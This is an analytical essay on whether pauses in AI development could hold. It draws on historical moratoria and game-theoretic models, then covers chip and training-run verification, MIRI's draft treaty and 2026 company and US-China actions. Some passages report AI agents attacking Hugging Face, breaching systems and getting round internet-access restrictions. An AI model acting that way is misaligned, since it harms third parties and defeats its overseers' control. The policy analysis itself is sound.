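By 2015, a method called CRISPR had made it much easier to edit genes, including those of embryos, whose descendants would inherit the changes. Several people who had taken part in Asilomar joined a call for scientists to hold off creating children this way. They presented the earlier pause as a precedent, according to *Trust in Science*. An international summit that December agreed that going ahead would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly supported it.

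He Jiankui's editing of human embryos looks very much like a case of the unilateralist's curse. In November 2018, the Shenzhen biophysicist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. He told shocked attendees at a conference that he felt proud. A third child was born the following year. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not raised a public alarm.

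A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Scientists from seven countries called for a formal global moratorium, but governments never adopted one. A Russian biologist said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for the same purpose, but he did not go through with it. So the norm against implanting edited embryos failed once and then recovered, with help from the criminal law. It could recover because the harm, though serious, was limited to exposing three children to unknown risks, which left time to punish He Jiankui as a warning to others.

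### Solar geoengineering

In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on geoengineering that people often call a global moratorium. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception* explains that the decision only invites governments to consider guidance against geoengineering until effective controls exist, and that it explicitly allows some small-scale research. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

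A small American company, Make Sunsets, was the first to test this restraint. In 2022, it released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico and began selling "cooling credits". Both supporters and opponents of geoengineering research condemned it, and Mexico quickly announced a ban, according to Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* The company moved its launches to Nevada. The episode had no measurable effect on the climate, but it showed how easily an actor can move from a country that forbids an activity to one that doesn't.

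No government is known to have tried to cool the planet in this way, so the 2010 decision has not yet been tested by a free-driver and should not be given much credit for the lack of attempts.

### Whether moratoria bind only the responsible

Just Security opposes a geoengineering moratorium even though it agrees that deployment would be premature. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so states that want to keep their options open would weaken the terms or refuse to sign. Strict terms would therefore bind only states that were already behaving responsibly. The article adds that a moratorium could deter funders, push some research out of public view, and be hard to end. The 1982 pause in commercial whaling, for example, was supposed to last until scientists had assessed the stocks, but it has become a de facto ban. Just Security would prefer that governments, researchers and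 funders simply say that deployment is premature.

The academic who wrote the reply in Legal Planet signed a call for governments not to use or develop geoengineering, but he would treat it as a moratorium, not a permanent ban. He thinks a pause would give countries time to decide whether fair governance is possible. It need not stop research, since the London Convention's rules on ocean fertilisation already forbid commercial projects but allow legitimate science. He worries more that a large American research programme would make geoengineering seem normal and give governments an excuse to delay cutting emissions.

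The objection that moratoria bind only responsible parties is partly right, but how much it matters depends on what those parties would have done without a moratorium. Suppose five governments each have a 10% chance of deploying geoengineering in the next decade, and two of them would ignore any moratorium. The chance that at least one deploys is 41%. If a moratorium reduces the other three governments' chances to 2% each, the total falls to 24%. But if those three were already so cautious that their chances were 2% without a moratorium, reducing them to zero would lower the total only from 24% to 19%.

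Whaling suggests that a moratorium can be useful despite holdouts. Norway lodged an objection and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left the whaling commission in 2019, yet countries kill far fewer whales than they did before the moratorium. Partial compliance helped because each whale spared counts, but it would have helped little if one ship could have killed them all. Just Security admits that its preferred norm would not stop an irresponsible state either, so the choice between a norm and a moratorium has to depend on other drawbacks, such as lost research.

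A moratorium that binds only responsible actors could do more damage in AI than in geoengineering, because a careful AI developer that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. A country that declines to cool the planet doesn't make its neighbour's cooling more dangerous, although it may learn less about how to respond.

### How far the pattern holds

| Attempt | Who could act alone | What acting would gain | How others would find out | What others did | Did restraint survive? |
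|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Each nuclear power, and France | Better weapons | Easily for large tests, less so underground | Resumed testing | For almost three years |
| Biological weapons | Any state with laboratories | A secret weapon of doubtful use | Defectors or accidents | Protested for years | In the United States but not in the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA | Any well-equipped laboratory | Scientific credit | Publication | Nothing, as no breach came to light | Yes, for seven months |
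| Edited children | Any skilled fertility team | Fame, or a perceived medical benefit | The scientist's own announcement | Prison and new laws | Yes, after one breach |
| Solar geoengineering | Dozens of governments, and small firms on a tiny scale | Cooling, or sales of credits | Easily at full scale | Condemnation and a Mexican ban | Yes, but barely tested |

Professional norms tended to hold when there was little to gain from breaking them and a breach would be noticed, and unverified restraint tended to fail when the military gain was large, but several of the cases fit this pattern badly. The Soviet Union broke the test moratorium openly, so the certainty of being noticed was not enough to prevent a breach. He Jiankui broke a professional norm for fairly little gain, and he could hide his work until the children were born. The United States gave up biological weapons without inspections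 and did not cheat.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty held between rivals with a great deal at stake because a violation would have been obvious and underground testing was a tolerable substitute. The later halt to all nuclear test explosions is more impressive. The five largest nuclear powers had all stopped by 1996, and none is known to have resumed for more than a quarter of a century, although the comprehensive ban they signed has never come into force. By then they had data from about 2,000 tests and could do much of the remaining work on computers, so they needed new explosions less than Soviet weapons designers had under Khrushchev. A worldwide monitoring network also made cheating harder to hide.

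The pattern would be more accurate if it were based on how much a party thinks it would give up, allowing for substitutes, and whether it could profit from cheating before others reacted. By this test, the size of the military benefit matters less than the advantage a party expects to keep if it cheats.

Five cases cannot establish this, especially when people remember them because they were dramatic. One speaker told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar has become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways. Cobb writes that the debate over recombinant DNA was "very much a minority affair" at the time and that most molecular biologists took no part. Historians also have no record of scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea, or of governments that never proposed a moratorium because they expected a refusal. Secret breaches, meanwhile, make a moratorium look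 more successful than it was. If nobody had defected from the Soviet Union in 1989, the Biological Weapons Convention might have counted as a success for much longer.

### What AI has in common with these cases

AI most resembles nuclear testing in the rivalry between a few leading powers and in the advantage of preparing during a pause. A pause in training large models would leave companies free to improve their algorithms, design chips and collect data, and whoever had prepared best would gain most when it ended. Kennedy's complaint about standby laboratories would also apply, since talented engineers would probably leave a company that had nothing for them to build. But a training run produces no signal like the one that lets monitoring stations around the world detect a large nuclear test.

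The Soviet biological programme shows how weapons work can look civilian. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment it needs to make weapons, and AI data centres are just as versatile. A government might also sign an agreement sincerely while its own officials hide violations from it, although Gorbachev knew the Soviet programme existed.

AI researchers have often compared themselves with the biologists of 1974, and some met at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on their own principles. Both groups warned about their own work before anyone could demonstrate the harm. But there were no gene-cloning products to sell in 1974, whereas AI companies would have to give up large revenues, and no single funder can pressure them as the NIH could pressure American biologists. AI companies also do much of their work in private, so one that broke a moratorium could profit without publishing anything.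 Asilomar may be a poor model in any case. *Taking responsibility* argues that self-governance protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually made the public distrust them.

He Jiankui's experiment is closest to what could happen with published model weights, where thousands of people are able to act and one of them is sure that the rest are too timid. As with AI, a single decision about geoengineering can affect the whole world, but geoengineering is slower.

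Two features of AI have no real precedent in any of the five cases. First, AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, can help to build its own successor, so a company that pauses the training of new models but keeps using its existing ones may still be making progress towards the system it has promised not to build. Second, a party that breaks a moratorium might become too powerful to punish. Earlier violators faced consequences: the United States tested nuclear weapons within weeks of the Soviet Union's tests, and He Jiankui went to prison. If a superintelligence gave its owner as much power as some people expect, the other parties might discover the breach and be unable to do anything about it.

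## What makes a conditional pause hold

A state that fears it could not punish a rival for cheating afterwards may still agree to a pause if it expects to detect a breach in time, or if it trusts the rival enough to go without checks. The assurances it needs depend on the kind of pause. It can stop alone regardless of what others do, promise to stop for as long as its rivals do, or sign a treaty that takes effect only once enough capable states have joined.

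In the running example from Abraham and colleagues, a country gains 16 from racing, before subtracting the shared cost. If that cost is 10, a country that stops unconditionally leaves its rival with an incentive to race alone. A promise to stop only as long as the rival does includes a threat to resume. As in their repeated game, that threat can sustain restraint, but only if each side would notice a breach before AGI arrives.

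A treaty that takes effect only after a set number of states have joined protects the first to sign, since they don't have to stop before then. The drafters have to choose that number. Suppose five states could build a dangerous system and each has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others. A treaty that requires all five has a 59% chance of taking effect. Requiring only four raises the chance to 92%, but there is about a 33% chance that the treaty takes effect with one capable state outside it.

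The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. More than 170 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force because several of the 44 have not. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty could name far fewer states, but the United States and China would have to be among them, so either could block it.

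### How much confidence a pause requires

Without checks, a state has to rely on its own estimate of what its rival will do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses, *c* the shared cost and *g* the gain from racing, which in Abraham and colleagues' model is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Racing gains *g* whatever the rival does, but it adds the cost *c* only if the rival would have paused. Pausing is therefore better if *pc* is greater than *g*, or

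*p* > *g*/*c*.

If *c* is smaller than *g*, no amount of confidence is enough to make the pause hold, so it has to depend on the threat to resume. A country that cheats gains *g* − *c* if its rival notices too late, and loses *c* if the rival notices in time and starts racing too. Cheating therefore loses on average if the chance of discovery in time is above 1 − *c*/*g*. The table applies both formulas with *g* = 16.

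| Shared cost | Confidence needed to pause without checks | Chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No confidence is enough | 69% |
| 10 | No confidence is enough | 38% |
| 20 | 80% | None, if each side trusts the other |
| 100 | 16% | None, if each side trusts the other |

A government that is very afraid of AI can pause on fairly weak evidence that its rival will pause too, while one that is only moderately worried needs to be nearly certain. This partly explains why people who think an international pause would be good disagree about whether to risk one.

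Doubt can also spread from one government to another. Suppose each side thinks there is a 15% chance that the other will race no matter what, a 10% chance that it puts the shared cost at 18, and a 75% chance that it puts it at 20. A government that puts the cost at 18 needs to be 89% confident that the other side will pause before it pauses itself, but it can't be more than 85% confident, so it races. That leaves at most a 75% chance that the other side pauses, which is too low for a government that puts the cost at 20, so it races too. Nobody pauses, even though each side probably faces a rival that would like both to pause. If the chance of a determined racer were 5% instead of 15%, every other kind of government could pause.

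Reducing *g* lowers the required confidence without making anyone more afraid. If a country that had paused could catch up faster after discovering a breach, so that *x* rose from 0.3 to 0.4, *g* would fall from 16 to 8. With a shared cost of 20, the required confidence would fall from 80% to 40%. Keeping trained staff and working computers available during a pause therefore makes the pause easier to trust, but also makes cheating easier.

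### What inspectors should look for

An inspection can show whether a rival is keeping the agreement, but it can also reveal how capable the rival's AI is, and that knowledge may make things worse.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which knowing the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of catastrophe. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids a catastrophe with a probability equal to its care. Suppose there are two teams, each considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, and their capabilities are set at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a care of 0.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its care equal to its lead, because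 being more careful could let the other team win. The lead averages one third, so the risk rises to 67%.

Two teams that know they are level keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other, until neither takes any. A team that knows it is 0.8 ahead can be more careful than if it didn't know its lead. Knowing the gap therefore helps when the gap is wide and does harm when it is narrow, and in this example the lead is above 0.5 only a quarter of the time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find similar opposing effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing for a technology that could cause a disaster.

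Both models describe races, but they are relevant to a pause because a pause can collapse into a race. If inspectors had just told two governments that their best systems were equally good, that race would be the most reckless kind. Inspectors would do better to answer narrow questions, such as whether a data centre has carried out a training run above the agreed limit, without assessing model quality. Some information would still leak out, since governments could infer a good deal about who is ahead from a count of each side's chips.

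The required confidence also determines how good the inspections need to be. Suppose a government starts out 60% confident that its rival is complying, and that inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 5% of the time. If they catch 80% of violators, a clean report raises its confidence to 88%, which is enough to pause when the shared cost is 20. If they catch only half, a clean report raises it to 74%, which is too low. When the shared cost is 100, the initial 60% is enough to pause without inspections.

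### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) examines several possible agreements and concludes that states could verify many of them, though some methods need further development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, some built into AI chips, some in separate devices attached to the chips, and others that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Several layers are needed because each has weaknesses, and many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attempt to fool them.

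Inspectors verifying a pause would naturally start with chips, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, record where each one goes and visit to confirm that it is still there. They couldn't easily account for the millions already sold. If there were ten million advanced chips in the world and inspectors found 98% of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for a very large training run.

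Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 leading chips uses well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and releases that power as heat, though a site with 5,000 chips might pass for a factory. Inspectors could also restrict the cables between groups of chips to limit how fast data moves between them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data continually, while a chatbot can answer each user with a handful of chips. A data centre with slow links could therefore serve customers but would be poor at training. However, developers are learning to train models over slower connections, so this restriction may become less effective.

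The most ambitious step is to inspect the training itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation to check that the recorded training produced those fingerprints. If the developer had trained something else, the record would not account for the fingerprints.

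Inspectors would need to examine relatively few chips to find one used by a secret project. If the project used 5% of all chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance. The total number of chips hardly affects these figures, but the sample has to come from all of them. Inspectors can't select chips that are missing from the register, so the method depends on a complete count.

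Insiders who report violations may be the best check on whatever the count misses. If 200 people worked on a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them reported it that year. This assumes that they decide independently and have somewhere safe to report. Yet the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its first important defector did not appear until 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

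Existing models can help with AI research during a pause on training, so inspectors would also have to check what those models were doing. Distinguishing AI research from ordinary programming is much harder than detecting a large training run, and inspectors might have to read a company's most valuable secrets to do it.

### Making a breach unprofitable

Penalties can make up for imperfect inspections, within limits. Take the example with a shared cost of 10, in which a country gains 6 by cheating unnoticed and loses 10 if its rival notices in time. If *d* is the chance of timely discovery, an added penalty *P* deters cheating when

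*d*(10 + *P*) > 6(1 − *d*).

If the chance of discovery, *d*, is above 38%, no penalty is necessary. The penalty has to be more than 14 at 20%, more than 44 at 10%, and more than 104 at 5%, which is greater than the value of getting AGI first. Doubling a low chance of discovery deters violations more than doubling the penalty does.

Trade measures are the most obvious penalty. A coalition that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could deny a violator new chips, chipmaking machines and spare parts. This would do little at first to a country with a large stockpile, so it works better against slow violations than fast ones. The penalty also has to depend on behaviour, because a state that already faces the restrictions while complying loses nothing more by cheating.

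Sharing benefits reduces the temptation to race instead. If a scheme for sharing technology raised the value of coming second, *B*, from 20 to 60, the gain from racing would fall from 16 to 8. That is less than a shared cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust game. The problem with Tan's prize-sharing scheme also makes it hard to believe a promise that the eventual winner will share. But during a pause, before anyone has won, countries could immediately share medicines, software and other products of existing AI, and stop sharing with any country that broke the agreement. Each government would then have benefits to lose every year, instead of a promise about what happens at the end.

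The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses this kind of bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Most have kept to the agreement for more than half a century. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

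### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal under supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

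The limit of sixteen chips is strict because a group just below it couldn't break the rule on training within any useful time. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The limit also means that inspectors would have to know about equipment worth perhaps half a million dollars, which many universities and ordinary companies own.

Better algorithms would erode these limits, as they would any limit on computing power, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a new algorithm can start as an idea in someone's head or a few lines on a whiteboard, leaving inspectors little to find. MIRI can fairly reply that restricting computers also slows work on algorithms, since researchers usually need large experiments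 to learn whether an idea works. Still, enforcing the ban would require police powers that many democracies would hesitate to grant, and physicists might be investigated for mathematics they thought was harmless.

States that don't join are a problem for any such treaty. Under the draft, members would keep chips out of unmonitored facilities, including those in non-member states, and could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions. If sanctions failed, they could disable the project by cyberattack or force. These measures follow from MIRI's view that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. But the treaty can't give members a right to attack outsiders that the UN Charter denies them. The Security Council can authorise force, though, and if both the United States and China belonged to the treaty, each would have less reason to veto a resolution that did so.

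MIRI acknowledges that governments are not yet willing to adopt the agreement, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The draft is most useful for showing what a strict agreement would require. A government that finds its provisions intolerable can see which ones it would have to weaken and what risk it would accept by doing so.

### Who would control the pause, and what it would cost

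An agency able to inspect every large data centre would have considerable power. It could favour some countries, leak secrets or decide which companies may train models at all. A national government could use the same equipment to watch its citizens. A pause would also preserve the advantage of whoever is ahead now. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs safeguards against abuse. Inspectors who can only check whether a training run exceeded a limit have less to misuse than inspectors with full access, and a treaty that expires unless its members renew it gives them a way to remove a bad agency. A race would also concentrate power, perhaps in one company, so the fair comparison is between an agency that several governments control and a race winner outside their control.

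A pause would delay real benefits, and deaths from a delayed cure matter as much as deaths from an accident. Suppose the world loses 5 units of benefit for each year without new systems, or 50 over a ten-year pause. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of one by more than 5 percentage points. If the loss would be only 100 units, the pause has to lower that chance by more than 50 points. Continuing to use existing systems would reduce the annual loss.

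The calculation counts only a lasting reduction in risk. If researchers learned nothing about safety during the ten years and then built the same system, the pause would have delayed the danger without reducing it. An agreement therefore needs to specify what work should continue during the pause and what evidence would end it.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that promise and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is reasonable for a single company, because pausing in a close race may only let a less careful developer take the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the frontrunner can pause and lose little.

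Anthropic's condition of having a significant lead works badly as a rule for the whole industry, because at most one company can have such a lead. If every developer adopted the condition, none would pause in a close race, when competitors have the strongest reason to cut corners. A promise to pause if the others pause could apply to all developers at once.

OpenAI did pause some of its work unilaterally. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it put training meant for deployment on hold for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer,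 after incidents of its own.

These halts show that a leading company will sometimes give up time in a race. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so stopping is in its own interest even if no rival follows. OpenAI also decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and by late 2026 its subscribers could use GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates Critical. The halts are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger that fell mainly on others.

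In September, Amodei tried to move from separate decisions to a joint one. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that companies first let independent evaluators work inside them and then coordinate the pace of development, with governments eventually cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Starting with evaluators makes sense because they are a small burden compared with a halt and could later confirm that a competitor had stopped. Coordinating the pace is harder because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, so companies would probably want the government's permission first.

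The White House took a weaker approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). In the penalty formula, the auditor might raise the chance of discovery, but the only penalty is embarrassment. That may deter breaches that gain a company little, but it would hardly stop a company that believed it was months from superintelligence. The accord also places no duties on companies in China.

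### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November".

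It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Neither side is known to have announced afterwards that the meeting happened or produced any result. Either way, the dialogue has not publicly produced a limit on developing or deploying AI.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, listed practical questions that China and the US might settle at their November dialogue on AI: what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how soon, and in how much detail. It also called for consequences for a side that fails to report. A pause would need answers to the same questions, because an agreement to stop when AI becomes dangerous would have little effect if the parties defined danger differently.

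Even the incident channel is still mostly an intention. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks anything affecting control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

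Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, or it will have nothing to pass on. A hotline between governments would not have shortened OpenAI's delays over the Australian breach.

A working channel could give each side evidence about the other, though it would not restrain either. Suppose Washington is 60% confident that Beijing deals with it honestly, and that an honest government would report an embarrassing incident 70% of the time and a dishonest one 30%. One such report would raise Washington's confidence to 78%, and a second to 89%. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 20, that would be enough for it to pause. Reports of trivial incidents would raise its confidence much less, because a government that planned to cheat could send them just as easily.

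When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

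The military understanding may hold, at least for the most serious decisions. Leaders have their own reasons to keep machines from starting wars without them, so neither side gives up much. By contrast, a country could gain a lot by cheating on a pause in developing advanced AI, and there would be no inspectors. The military understanding's success would therefore be only modest evidence that a pause could work.

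American chip policy shows the difficulty with penalties. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips. China objected and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent defended the restrictions and said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, though Chinese companies were ordering few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because the restrictions apply whether or not China slows its AI development, they give it no reason to slow. Washington could offer to relax them in return for inspections, but the offer becomes less attractive as China learns to make its own chips.

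Bessent also argues that America's lead is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this will see coming second as a threat as well as a disappointment. In the formula, that belief lowers *B* and raises *g*, so Washington would need more confidence in China before stopping. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He sees China as behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

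After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That position rules out a pause on terms like MIRI's, but perhaps not a shared testing standard. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could require this of its own companies without first trusting the other, and inspectors could check the test records if the two later agreed to stop. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
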